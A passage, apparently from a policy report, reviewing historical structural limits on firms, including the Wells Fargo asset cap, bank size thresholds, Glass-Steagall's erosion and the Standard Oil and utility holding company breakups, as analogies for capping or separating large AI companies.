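On the night the cap was announced, Wells Fargo estimated that it would reduce the bank's 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). By August 2020 the bank had missed out on about $4 billion in profit, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020). Its market value fell from nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion five years later, while Bank of America's fell by only 12 percent and JPMorgan's rose slightly. The cap can't account for all of Wells Fargo's decline, since its scandals also hurt the bank.

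Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, Wells Fargo's assets barely changed, while those of its large American peers grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent. JPMorgan added nearly $2 trillion, about as much as Wells Fargo's total assets, and Bank of America added about $1 trillion (Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*). Wells Fargo slipped from third place to fourth.

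Some of the deposits that Wells Fargo turned away or never attracted went to regional banks rather than to these giants. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, studied where the deposits went in a co-written paper on the cap and bank fragility. He told Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, that Wells Fargo had lost 2.2 percent of all American bank deposits because of the cap. He said the bank had protected its household and small retail deposits and given up larger corporate ones, and that regional banks had taken "a lot" of what it gave up.

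With national deposits at roughly $18 trillion, 2.2 percent is about $400 billion. According to Capital Brief, the Wall Street Journal reached a similar figure by a simpler method, estimating that Wells Fargo might have added $400 billion in deposits if they had grown as fast as the national total between 2019 and 2024. Regional banks together added around $1 trillion over those years. The Journal's estimate may attribute too much of the gap to the cap, because customers would probably have trusted Wells Fargo less than other banks after the scandals.

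The move to regional banks could have made the banking system more fragile, though supporters of structural caps might welcome it. Corporate deposits often exceed the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, which gives their owners a reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. Heavy reliance on uninsured deposits helped to bring down Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic in 2023. The cap may have moved such deposits out of a bank that most people expected the government to rescue and into smaller banks with less certain support. The totals alone don't show whether the displaced money contributed to any failure, and Silicon Valley Bank had other reasons to grow, chiefly a boom among its technology customers.

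Wells Fargo's results after the cap was lifted are consistent with Vij's account. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's assets grew by $82 billion and passed $2 trillion for the first time (*Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*). At its main banking subsidiary, uninsured deposits rose from about 46 to 51 percent of the total in the year to June 2026, according to EconoMonitor's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2026), which would be expected if large corporate depositors were returning. Its main capital ratio fell by 1.2 percentage points over the same year. In October 2026, Wells Fargo was still the fourth-largest American lender. Shetti's *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (2026) reported that month that the end of the cap had given it more room to compete for loans.

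The cap held the bank's size down for seven years. It did much less to limit concentration among the largest banks, because it applied to only one of them and the others kept growing. A cap on one AI company would have the same weakness, since customers could move to its largest rivals.

Regulators evidently thought the penalty was worth using again. In October 2024, after investigations into money laundering, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency limited the American retail banking operations of TD Bank, a Canadian bank, to $434 billion in assets.

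### Banks that stop just short of a line

Wells Fargo had no choice about its limit, but many smaller banks choose to stay below a size threshold because stricter rules apply above it. A bank may cross such a threshold if it accepts the extra rules, so the threshold is not a structural cap. Still, banks' behaviour near thresholds gives some idea of how far firms will go to avoid a burden that depends on their size.

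Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks became subject to stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, at $10 billion of assets, and many more rules applied above $50 billion. Federal Reserve economists found that banks may have been holding back their growth to avoid such rules (*US banks duck below asset thresholds to avoid rules*).

Economists look for this behaviour, which they call bunching, by counting banks on either side of a threshold. Large banks are rarer than small ones, so without a threshold the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. Suppose the smooth pattern predicts 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 16 between $10 billion and $11 billion. If the real numbers are 27 and 9, about seven banks have apparently stayed below $10 billion to avoid the rules.

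Researchers can use the same data to estimate what the rules cost a bank. A bank that would have grown only slightly past the $10 billion line loses little by stopping there, while one that would have reached $13 billion loses a lot by stopping and will probably cross. A bank somewhere between them would do equally well either way. Researchers find it by looking for the size at which the number of banks returns to normal. If that size is $11 billion, and the bank would earn $5 million a year more there than at $10 billion before paying for the extra rules, then the rules must cost it about $5 million a year.

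This estimate depends on guessing correctly how many banks there would have been without the threshold, and on banks being able to control their size closely. It also leaves out the rules' benefits to the public. Its advantage is that it relies on what banks do rather than what they tell regulators. Columbia Business School's *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse* (2023) reported research showing that banks tend to overclaim the costs of regulation. A regulator setting a cap on AI companies should expect similar exaggeration, but it could not easily use bunching to check their claims, because the companies with the largest stocks of chips are too few to form a smooth pattern.

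When regulators move a size threshold, firms can start bunching just below the new one. In 2019, US regulators replaced the single category of large banks above $50 billion with four categories, with stricter rules at each successive threshold. Bunching just below $50 billion then declined, but some banks bunched just below $100 billion and $250 billion instead, so the graduated rules did not end the incentive to stay below a threshold. The evidence at the higher thresholds is thinner because only a few dozen American banks are that large.

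When a bank crosses the limit, its customers may bear some of the cost. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, found that banks passing $10 billion raised the margin they charged over a benchmark interest rate on small business loans. A bank that stays below the limit avoids this cost but may make fewer loans.

Some banks respond by merging, according to *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, published by ICLE, a law and economics research centre that is often critical of regulation. If much of the cost of a rule begins when a bank crosses $10 billion in assets, a bank with $9.9 billion has little reason to grow to $10.1 billion. It may do better to buy another bank and spread the cost over $15 billion. A rule meant to burden large banks could then encourage some medium-sized ones to merge.

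ICLE also objects that legislators rarely update thresholds. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, limits the debit card fees that banks with at least $10 billion of assets can receive. It covered about 80 banks when Congress passed it and now covers roughly 130. An absolute cap on AI chips would tighten much faster, because the largest AI companies add computing power far more quickly than banks add assets.

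Despite these objections, ICLE accepts that thresholds can serve legitimate purposes when they match measurable risks. It proposes indexing them and using graduated bands of supervision, so that a small increase in size doesn't sharply increase a firm's obligations.

### A charge that rises with size

Regulators already apply something like a graduated charge, called a capital surcharge, to the world's most important banks. These banks must fund themselves with extra capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. The more damage a bank's failure would do, the more extra capital it needs.

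Regulators estimate that damage with a score based on 12 indicators in five categories: the bank's size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its cross-border activity. Under the international standard, a bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally important. Eight American banks clearly exceeded that level at the end of 2016, according to Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated*.

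One of the eight, State Street, fell just below the $250 billion asset line that the Senate was then proposing for stricter regulation. State Street's main business is holding and keeping records of securities for large investors, so it is more important to other firms than its assets suggest. A rule based only on assets could have missed it.

The score also has no natural cutoff. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) noted that each bank differs only slightly from those closest to it in size, and that no score clearly separates the dangerous banks from the rest. If the danger rises gradually, a charge that rises with it fits better than a rule that allows a bank to have $249 billion of assets but not $251 billion.

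Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a surcharge of 1 percent, and further growth would raise its score enough to increase the surcharge to 1.5 percent. On its existing assets alone, it would then need $15 billion of extra capital instead of $10 billion. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing does, the additional $5 billion costs it $250 million a year. The bank will grow if it expects to earn more than that by doing so. Otherwise it will stay where it is or reduce its score by becoming simpler. Because the surcharge rises in steps, a bank near the top of a band still has some reason to trim its score, but moving into the next band costs it far less than breaking a hard cap would.

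A charge cannot guarantee that a firm stays below a particular size, however. JPMorgan has faced the surcharge for years and still added nearly $2 trillion of assets while Wells Fargo did not grow. Bank regulators may find that tolerable, because the extra capital makes a large bank less likely to fail. But a payment from a large AI company would not by itself make the company's systems safer or its power easier to check. Regulators would also have to tighten security and oversight requirements as the company's compute grew, and even then a company rich enough to meet them could keep growing.

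## How was the separation of commercial and investment banking enforced, and why did it end?

A separation rule keeps a firm out of certain businesses but, unlike a size limit, lets it grow as large as it likes. The best-known American example is the Glass-Steagall Act, the usual name for four sections of the Banking Act of 1933. Those sections separated commercial banking (taking deposits and making loans) from investment banking (underwriting and trading securities such as shares and bonds). An underwriter helps a company raise money by selling its new securities to investors, and often bears the loss if they sell badly.

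Congress acted after waves of bank failures and during a Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora. The investigators found that banks had used companies they owned, called securities affiliates, to speculate in the banks' own shares. Banks had also referred depositors who wanted impartial advice to these affiliates, which sold the depositors securities that the affiliates wanted to get rid of.

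### What the act prohibited

The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*. Sections 16 and 21 restricted what a single company could do, while sections 20 and 32 restricted ties between companies.

| Section | What it prohibited | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A national bank underwriting or dealing in most securities, with exceptions such as government bonds | In force, as amended |
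| 20 | A bank in the Federal Reserve System having an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities work | Repealed in 1999 |
| 21 | A securities firm taking deposits | In force, as amended |
| 32 | A bank in the Federal Reserve System sharing directors with a securities firm | Repealed in 1999 |

J.P. Morgan & Co. did both kinds of business and had to choose one. It remained a commercial bank, and some of its partners and employees left to found a securities firm, Morgan Stanley. Most other large banks had less to give up, because they had dissolved their securities affiliates before Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act. So the law mainly stopped banks from returning to a business they had just left, which is easier than breaking up profitable firms.

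The act did not limit the size of either firm or stop the two from working together. A bank could still make a loan and sell it to an unaffiliated securities firm. The separation was also never complete. The Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* emphasises that Section 32 let the Federal Reserve permit shared directors where it saw no conflict with the public interest.

### Two words in section 20

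Section 20 banned only securities affiliates "engaged principally" in the restricted work, and Congress had not defined the phrase. In 1987 the Federal Reserve first relied on the phrase to let bank affiliates underwrite securities that banks themselves could not. J.P. Morgan was among the first three companies to win approval.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) explains how the Board turned the words "engaged principally" into a number. The Board reasoned that "principally" must allow some underwriting. It chose a meaning closer to "substantial", which was stricter than the "chief" or "largest" that the banks wanted. The banks' reading would have let restricted work make up as much as half of an affiliate's business. The Board capped this work at 5 percent of the affiliate's gross revenue, then raised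 the limit to 10 percent in 1989. In December 1996 it adopted a limit of 25 percent, which took effect the following March.

These increases let restricted revenue grow proportionally more than the limit itself, because restricted revenue also counts toward the total. Suppose an affiliate earns $900 million a year from unrestricted work. Under a 5 percent limit it can earn about $47 million from restricted securities, because $47 million is 5 percent of $947 million. Under a 10 percent limit it can earn $100 million, and under a 25 percent limit $300 million. Raising the limit fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, therefore allows more than six times as much restricted revenue.

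An affiliate could also make room under the limit by expanding its unrestricted work, such as trading government bonds. Revenue from that trading counted in the affiliate's total but not towards the limit, so a bank that wanted to underwrite more company shares could move more of its government bond business into the affiliate. Any cap set as a share of a total has this problem, because enlarging the total raises the amount the cap allows.

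At first the Federal Reserve also barred each affiliate from handling more than 5 percent of the national market in any one kind of security. The securities industry's trade group and seven bank holding companies challenged the 1987 orders from opposite sides in *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*. The appeals court upheld the revenue limit but struck down the market-share limit. It reasoned that Congress had worried about banks losing money on securities, and that a limit on market share did nothing to reduce that risk. After the ruling, section 20 allowed a bank's affiliate to become one of the country's largest underwriters, provided it had enough other revenue.

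The Federal Reserve gave practical reasons for raising the limit to 25 percent. Since 1989 affiliates had been able to underwrite shares and riskier bonds, which pay higher fees, while competition had cut their brokerage commissions. An affiliate could therefore break the limit while doing the same amount of restricted work as before. The Board had also supervised these companies, 41 of which had approval by then, for nine years and thought they had managed their risks well. It did enforce the limit, taking action against Swiss Bank Corporation in 1996 for exceeding it.

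Those reasons support some increase, but they don't explain why 25 percent was right when the Federal Reserve had earlier treated anything above 10 percent as substantial. The securities industry objected that the new limit would let banks join with the largest investment banks, which Congress had meant to prevent. The Federal Reserve replied that it had looked at a sample of those firms and was not convinced they could stay within it. Less than two years later, it approved Citicorp's merger with the owner of Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest U.S. securities firms.

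Courts made this kind of reinterpretation easier. In *Investment Company Institute v. Camp* (1971), the Supreme Court stopped banks from offering something much like a mutual fund. But it said that courts should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the banking laws, and that the regulator in this case had not offered one. Regulators then wrote long legal justifications for each new activity, and courts upheld most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

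Regulators had a reason to loosen the rule, because commercial banks were losing business. Large companies increasingly borrowed by selling securities to investors. Bank loans fell from about 22 percent of nonfinancial companies' liabilities in 1974 to 13.7 percent at the end of 1994. On this view, section 20 was keeping banks out of the part of finance that was growing. The regulator enforcing a ban on chipmakers "principally" developing AI models would have the same discretion, and would probably face the same pressure to use it.

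### Citigroup and repeal

In 1998 Travelers, an insurance and securities group with $420 billion of assets, applied to buy Citicorp, a bank holding company with $331 billion. The merged company, Citigroup, would be the largest commercial banking organisation in the world. By then Citigroup could keep Salomon Smith Barney as long as it stayed within the revenue limit. The main obstacle was that the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 did not allow a bank's parent company to underwrite insurance.

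The merger could go ahead because the act gives a new bank holding company two years to divest. The Federal Reserve Board (1998) described this period in its order as a right that needed no approval. Many commenters wanted the Board to wait until Congress had changed the law, or at least to demand a detailed plan for selling the insurance business. The Board refused because the prohibited activities would make up less than 15 percent of the merged company's assets and Travelers had promised to comply in time.

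Citigroup never had to sell most of these businesses, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed sections 20 and 32 and let banks, securities firms and insurers share a parent company. In October 2000 the Federal Reserve gave Citigroup an extra year to deal with the remaining businesses, which by then made up less than 2 percent of its assets (Insurance Journal (2000)).

Congress had given companies this time to sell businesses in an orderly way and at a fair price. But the law might also change in that time, and a merged company as large as Citigroup had a strong reason to press for the change. Requiring divestiture before a merger closed would have prevented Citigroup from keeping its businesses while it waited for the law to change, but it would also have forced sellers to accept worse prices.

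The repeal was partial. A bank itself still can't underwrite most securities, and a securities firm can't take deposits. The two can now be sister companies under one parent, but separate laws limit loans and other dealings between them.

### How companies stayed outside the perimeter

Three other parts of the banking laws had gaps in what they covered. Congress eventually closed one gap, mostly closed another and gave up trying to close the third.

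The 1956 act grew out of alarm about Transamerica, a company that had controlled dozens of banks as well as insurance and other businesses. Congress found little evidence that Transamerica had abused its position, but legislators feared that such groups might steer credit towards their own companies and away from rivals. The act separated banking from commerce in general, but according to the Federal Reserve, it covered only companies that held at least 25 percent of two or more banks. Falco reports in *Section 7 of the Clayton Act and “Control” in Bank Holding Company* that the Federal Reserve expected the act to apply to 46 companies, and that Congress exempted companies with only one bank because there were few of them.

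That exemption had no size limit. A manufacturer could buy the largest bank in the country if it bought only that one, and a bank could place itself under a new parent company that also owned other businesses. In December 1970 Congress brought almost all of these companies under the act (Richmond Fed).

While closing that gap, Congress widened another. The 1956 act had defined a bank so broadly that it covered some small industrial lenders nobody wanted to regulate. Congress therefore narrowed the definition in 1966 to institutions whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw money on demand. In 1970 it narrowed the definition again, to those that also made commercial loans. A company could then avoid the act by giving up either demand deposits or commercial loans.

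The resulting institutions were called "nonbank banks". Some offered accounts that worked like checking accounts but reserved a right, almost never used, to demand notice before a withdrawal. Others offered ordinary checking accounts but made no business loans. According to Zywicki's *Tear Down This Wall* (2026), a paper for ICLE, when the retailer Sears bought a bank in 1985 to support its new Discover credit card, it gave up the bank's commercial lending powers to stay outside the act.

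In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by redefining both halves of the test. It counted deposits that customers could withdraw on demand "as a matter of practice", and it treated buying certain short-term securities as commercial lending. Dimension Financial, which had applied to open 31 limited-service banks in 25 states, was among the challengers. In January 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Reserve without dissent. The Court accepted that there were good arguments for regulating these institutions as banks, but it held that Congress had covered only deposits that customers had a "legal right" to withdraw on demand, and that a regulator could not extend this to deposits they could withdraw only by common practice.

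Regulators had also disagreed about nonbank banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency favoured them and had given preliminary approval to hundreds. Merrill Lynch, J.C. Penney and the conglomerate Gulf & Western were among the companies entering the business (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Congress changed the definition of a bank in 1987. The version in the U.S. Code (2010) covers any bank with federal deposit insurance, whatever loans it makes. To stay outside the act, a company now had to give up the insurance that made its deposits attractive. The change worked because this was a far greater sacrifice than giving up business loans.

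Even so, the 1987 law exempted industrial loan companies, which can hold insured deposits. Carmakers such as BMW and Toyota have used them to finance car sales. Walmart applied for one in 2005 but withdrew after fierce opposition (Wilmarth and Marshall, *Preserving the separation*). Pignanelli (2026), in *Not every company that wants a bank charter ought to get one*, described growing interest in the exemption, and Nissan withdrew an application the same month (Sanneh (2026), *Nissan pulls ILC application*).

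### Deposits by another name

The Banking Act of 1933 also banned interest on checking accounts and capped the interest on other deposits. These limits kept banks from competing for deposits with high rates that they would then have to cover through risky lending. The limits caused little trouble while market rates were low, but in the 1970s inflation pushed market rates far above the cap.

Securities firms responded with money-market funds. A fund sells shares to savers, usually at a steady price of one dollar, and uses the money to buy safe short-term debt such as Treasury bills. It passes the interest on to savers, less a fee, and lets them withdraw their money at short notice. To savers this looks like a bank account, but they legally own shares, not deposits, so neither the interest ceiling nor the ban on securities firms taking deposits applied.

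Suppose the ceiling on deposit interest was 5 percent and Treasury bills paid 12 percent. A saver with $10,000 would earn $500 a year at a bank and $1,150 from a fund that held the bills and charged a fee of half a percent. Banks could not legally match that rate, and small lenders holding long-term mortgages at low fixed rates could hardly have afforded to. Congress began to remove the ceiling in 1980.

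A rule meant to make banking safer had helped move a large part of it to firms with weaker supervision. Money market funds had no deposit insurance, although savers treated them as safe. In September 2008 one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on debt issued by a securities firm, and its shares fell below a dollar. Investors then rushed to withdraw from other funds, and the Treasury had to insure the funds temporarily to stop the run. The legal scholars Menand and Ricks write that products that work like deposits, but are not legally deposits, now match or exceed real deposits in value.

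### Did banks sell worse securities?

The case for Glass-Steagall rested partly on the claim that banks had sold bad securities to the public. In a 1994 article, Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this claim by comparing securities that bank affiliates underwrote between 1921 and 1929 with similar ones from independent investment banks. The affiliates' securities performed better. The article compared similar securities because the affiliates had handled higher-quality issues overall, which would have skewed a comparison of all issues in their favor.

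James Ang and Terry Richardson found a similar result the same year for bonds underwritten between 1926 and 1934. Bonds from bank affiliates defaulted less often and later sold for higher prices. They also paid lower interest when first sold, which suggests that investors expected them to be safer. The Federal Reserve Board cited both studies when it raised the revenue limit to 25 percent.

These results seriously weaken the claim that banks routinely cheated investors. Pecora's investigators could still have been right about particular banks, since an affiliate could sell mostly good bonds and still push a few terrible ones on its depositors. The results also come from a period before federal deposit insurance, which gave depositors less reason to watch what their bank was doing. Banks' behaviour in the 1920s is therefore an uncertain guide to how they would behave later.

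Evidence from after repeal suggests the opposite. A European Central Bank study, described by the Congressional Research Service, found that securities issued through large banks had a significantly higher default rate than those issued through independent securities firms. The researchers found no sign of the self-dealing that Pecora had described. Instead, the banks seem to have underestimated default risk as they tried to win market share in a business that was new to them. If so, part of the harm came from removing the barrier and might fade once the banks were established.

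Neither set of results settles whether the separation made banks safer. The economist George Benston found that before 1933, banks with securities businesses had failed less often than more specialised banks. That may reflect their size as much as their range of business, because large banks were more likely to have securities affiliates. Bank runs became much rarer after 1933, but the act that separated the two businesses also created deposit insurance, which is the more obvious explanation. Canada never separated them in this way, and its banks came through the Depression and the 2008 crisis with less instability than American ones.

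### Repeal and the 2008 crisis

In a 2013 speech, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, argued that repeal had replaced the caution of commercial banking with the aggressive culture of securities trading, leading firms protected by the government to take more risk and borrow more. James Lardner, writing for the think tank Demos in 2009, accepted that activities Glass-Steagall had allowed caused much of the crisis, but thought that commercial banks' dealings in swaps and other derivatives had made it worse.

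Three Republican members of the official inquiry into the crisis, Keith Hennessy, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, disagreed. Their dissent listed ten causes, none of which depended on banks and securities firms having the same owner. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, argued that the old law would have made the response harder, because JPMorgan could not have taken over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

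The details of the mortgage losses mostly support the second group. Glass-Steagall had always let banks make and hold home loans, and it had never stopped other lenders from making risky loans and selling them to investment banks, which turned them into securities. Section 16, which Congress did not repeal, still limited how many mortgage securities banks could buy if the securities were not backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bear Stearns had no large commercial bank attached to it, so a strict separation would not have prevented its failure.

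Repeal was therefore probably not a main cause of the crisis, though it may have added to the supply of bad mortgage securities. In Bernanke's example, the government dealt with a failing firm by letting JPMorgan grow, a drawback he was prepared to accept. It did the same with First Republic in 2023.

After the crisis, Congress partly restored the separation. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, generally bars banks from trading securities for their own profit but lets them trade for customers. It also covers banks' affiliates, so in that respect it is stricter than Glass-Steagall.

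### Should banks and commercial companies stay apart?

The 1999 act left the wider separation of banking and commerce largely in place, and the current dispute is over whether to keep it. Zywicki wants to end the separation. He argues that it made sense when many towns had only one or two banks, because a bank that also owned a shop could refuse credit to the shop's competitors. Borrowers can now turn to national banks, online lenders and investment funds, so he thinks few banks could still cut off a competitor's credit.

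He also argues that the barrier now works in only one direction. Technology companies and retailers offer payments and loans, often through a partner bank, while banks may not enter most other businesses. Starbucks, for example, held about $1.8 billion that customers had loaded onto cards and its app at the end of its 2025 financial year. *Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025) similarly found that the perimeter "barely exists" because other companies have moved into banking. *Say Bye-Bye to the Banking/Commerce Barrier* (Petrou) concluded that traditional banks need new powers quickly to survive.

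The ICLE paper proposes replacing the separation mainly with conduct rules. Congress could begin by letting banking groups own small commercial businesses, up to a set limit. Regulators could require the groups to keep these businesses in separate subsidiaries and deal with them on market terms. Other rules would stop a firm from favouring its own products and help customers move their data to a competitor.

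Arthur Wilmarth and Mickey Marshall had already defended the separation against a similar argument by Bonici, in *Ending the separation of banking and commerce myth*. Wilmarth is a law professor who has also called for a new Glass-Steagall Act (Wilmarth 2020, *Why it would be a huge mistake to allow Big Tech firms*). Marshall works for a trade group of small banks, which would face new competitors if the separation ended. They argue that a carmaker's bank has a reason to lend to people who can't afford the car, and no reason to lend to anyone buying from a competitor. They also argue that a bank owned by Google or Amazon could draw deposits away from local lenders and become so important that the government would have to rescue its parent.

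Their main example is General Electric, whose finance arm, GE Capital, owned an industrial loan company and received $139 billion of government support in the 2008 crisis. The case shows that a commercial company's finance business can endanger the whole group, but it is weaker evidence that owning an insured bank is dangerous, because the trouble came from GE Capital as a whole. Zywicki points out in reply that no commercially owned industrial loan company has ever failed at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. But the FDIC kept large commercial firms from acquiring one for about two decades, and it did not approve deposit insurance for industrial loan companies owned by Ford and General Motors until January 2026. The good record therefore comes from a small group of companies that regulators selected, and is weak evidence about what would happen if Amazon owned a bank.

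Omarova and Steele extend their argument for limiting a bank's size to limiting its businesses and affiliates, so better supervision would not answer their main objection. Zywicki's replacement rules would also depend on regulators enforcing them firmly for decades, and the ban on tying shows how such rules can weaken. But structural rules can weaken in the same way. The Federal Reserve raised the section 20 limit from 5 percent to 25 percent without any change in the statute.

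## What did the breakups of Standard Oil, the utility holding companies and AT&T achieve?

Glass-Steagall mostly kept banks out of a business they had already left. A hard cap or separation rule for AI would probably have to do more, because the companies it covered would already be large and profitable. The best-known American breakups of such companies are those of Standard Oil in 1911, the electricity and gas holding companies after 1935, and the telephone company AT&T in 1984.

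Only the utility breakups enforced a structural cap. Congress ordered the holding companies to shrink whether or not they had misbehaved. The other two breakups came from lawsuits under the Sherman Act of 1890, an antitrust law that does not make it an offence to be large. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) explains that the government must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that it gained that power by excluding competitors, not by skill alone. If the government proves this, a breakup is one possible remedy.

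### Standard Oil

Standard Oil began in Ohio in 1870 and came to control most American refining by buying competitors, winning favourable terms from railways and building its own pipelines. The Department of Justice sued in November 1906 and won at trial three years later. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on May 15, 1911, and gave the company six months to dissolve itself into about 34 parts, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, though Crandall counts 38.

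The order was easy to carry out. The parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, distributed its shares in the other companies to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Nobody had to find a buyer, agree on a price or divide a refinery.

But this method also left the new companies with the same owners. John D. Rockefeller, who had held about a quarter of the parent, now held about a quarter of each successor. Suppose one successor could earn an extra $1 million a year by cutting prices in a neighbour's territory, but the neighbour would lose $3 million. A shareholder with a quarter of both companies would gain $250,000 and lose $750,000, and so would prefer no price cut. Standard's lawyers had used this logic in the *Standard Oil* case, arguing that companies with common owners "were not independent or competitive" but parts of "a single business organism". The argument failed in court.

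The successors were also poorly placed to compete. The ten refining companies operated far from one another. Some had pipelines and sales networks. Standard of Kansas had neither, and South Penn Oil produced crude oil but had no pipelines. They had to keep doing business with their former sister companies.

A concentration index would not have shown any of this. Suppose the breakup had divided Standard's 64 percent of refining capacity equally among the ten refiners. The combined contribution of that capacity to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have fallen immediately from 64², or 4,096, to 10 × 6.4², or about 410, although the same people still owned the refineries.

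Common ownership faded as shareholders sold their shares or died. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) traces how the successors moved beyond their original territories and increasingly competed with one another over the following fifty years. By the end of that period, eight of them were among the country's eighteen largest oil companies. Two of the biggest, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

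Even so, Crandall doubts that the breakup made much difference. Standard's share of refining capacity had already fallen from 82 percent in 1899 to 64 percent in 1911, because competitors such as Gulf and the Texas Company had grown around new oilfields that Standard did not control. Its share of fuel oil sales had dropped from 85 to 31 percent. After 1911 the combined share of the Standard companies kept falling, but only slightly faster than before.

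Crandall also tested for an effect on crude oil, using annual figures from 1889 to 1917 and controlling for national output, electricity production and the opening of the western fields. He found no significant change in price after the breakup and, if anything, lower output. The test is weak because it covers only six years after the breakup, when the companies still had largely the same owners, and the First World War disrupted several of those years. Standard's power also lay mainly in transport and refining, and Crandall lacked the annual gasoline and kerosene prices needed to test the breakup's effect there.

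Some evidence suggests that breaking up Standard Oil benefited innovation. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9 percent after the breakup compared with similar technologies (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 24.6 percent). Because early records rarely name a patent's owner, Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a technology as oil-related if at least one of its 1930s patents had "oil" in the title or the owner's name. This method could favour technologies that grew because Americans bought cars. Their result does fit the history of a process, developed by the chemist William Burton, that extracted far more gasoline from crude oil. Standard's head office refused to pay for large-scale use of the process before 1911, but the newly independent Indiana company built the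 equipment for it soon after the breakup.

### The utility holding companies

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 applied to companies whose main business was owning shares in electricity and gas suppliers, without requiring proof of misconduct. By 1932 eight holding-company groups had gained control of nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity business with surprisingly little money.

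Suppose a local electricity company costs $100 million and raises $75 million of that from bonds and non-voting shares. The other $25 million comes from voting shares, so anyone with a little over $12.5 million can control the company. If a holding company raises that $12.5 million in the same way, about $1.6 million is enough to control both companies. With a second holding company above the first, about $200,000 is enough to control all three.

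These pyramids were fragile because a modest fall in local profits could wipe out the dividends at the top. Samuel Insull's Chicago group collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. The pyramids were also hard to regulate. States set electricity prices according to local companies' costs, but a parent in another state could inflate those costs by charging its subsidiaries for engineering and management.

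Section 11 of the act, which its opponents called the "death sentence", required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit each holding company to a single integrated system. An integrated electricity system consisted of plants and lines that were or could be connected, and that a company could run economically as a unit in one area or region. The system could not be so large that it lost the advantages of local management or became hard to regulate. A company could keep a second system only if separating it would sacrifice substantial economies, it lay in the same or an adjoining state, and the two systems together met the same size test. Section 11 also generally allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a local supplier.

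This was a structural cap with no numerical limit, so the SEC had to study each group's engineering, finances and geography to decide what the group could keep. Most of the large holding companies refused to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. In 1942 the SEC ordered the North American Company, which had about 80 companies in 17 states and the District of Columbia, to keep only the electricity business centred on St. Louis. North American fought the order until the Supreme Court upheld section 11 in 1946.

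The law gave companies a year to comply with an order, and the SEC could extend that by another year, but litigation and the Second World War made the process take far longer. Holding companies could propose their own plans, and the SEC then had to judge whether each plan was fair to bondholders, preferred shareholders and ordinary shareholders, whose claims conflicted. Standard Oil's parent had only needed to distribute shares, whereas breaking up a utility pyramid meant valuing the securities issued at each level. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

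The act did not create competition for customers. Most households still had one electricity supplier, but that supplier now belonged to a company that state regulators could follow. The effect on prices is harder to determine. Electricity had been getting cheaper before 1935 and kept getting cheaper for decades, mainly because power stations became larger and more efficient, and no clean comparison separates the effect of section 11 from that trend. The act clearly achieved its structural aim of matching the size of the companies to the reach of their regulators, which makes it the closest of the three precedents to a cap on AI companies intended to limit political power.

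Companies later found ways round the act. It presumed that a company holding 10 percent of a utility's voting shares controlled it, so in 2000 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, bought most of the economic interest in MidAmerican Energy but kept its share of the votes just under 10 percent. The SEC also loosened its reading of the act. That year it approved a merger between American Electric Power, centred on Ohio, and a Texas group, on the theory that a contract to send power over other companies' lines made the two a single system. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2002 because the SEC had not justified it properly, but the merger stood.

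By then the SEC had itself recommended repeal. Supporters argued that state and federal energy regulators could now police the companies and that the act was keeping out investment. Consumer groups expected another wave of consolidation. Congress repealed the act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, effective February 2006, and gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission more power to review utility mergers and inspect holding companies' books. Berkshire converted its stake into voting control within days and bought another large utility, PacifiCorp, the following month.

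### AT&T and the decree of 1956

AT&T's companies, known together as the Bell System, supplied most of the country's local telephone service and nearly all its long-distance service. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made over 90 percent of American telephone equipment using research from Bell Laboratories.

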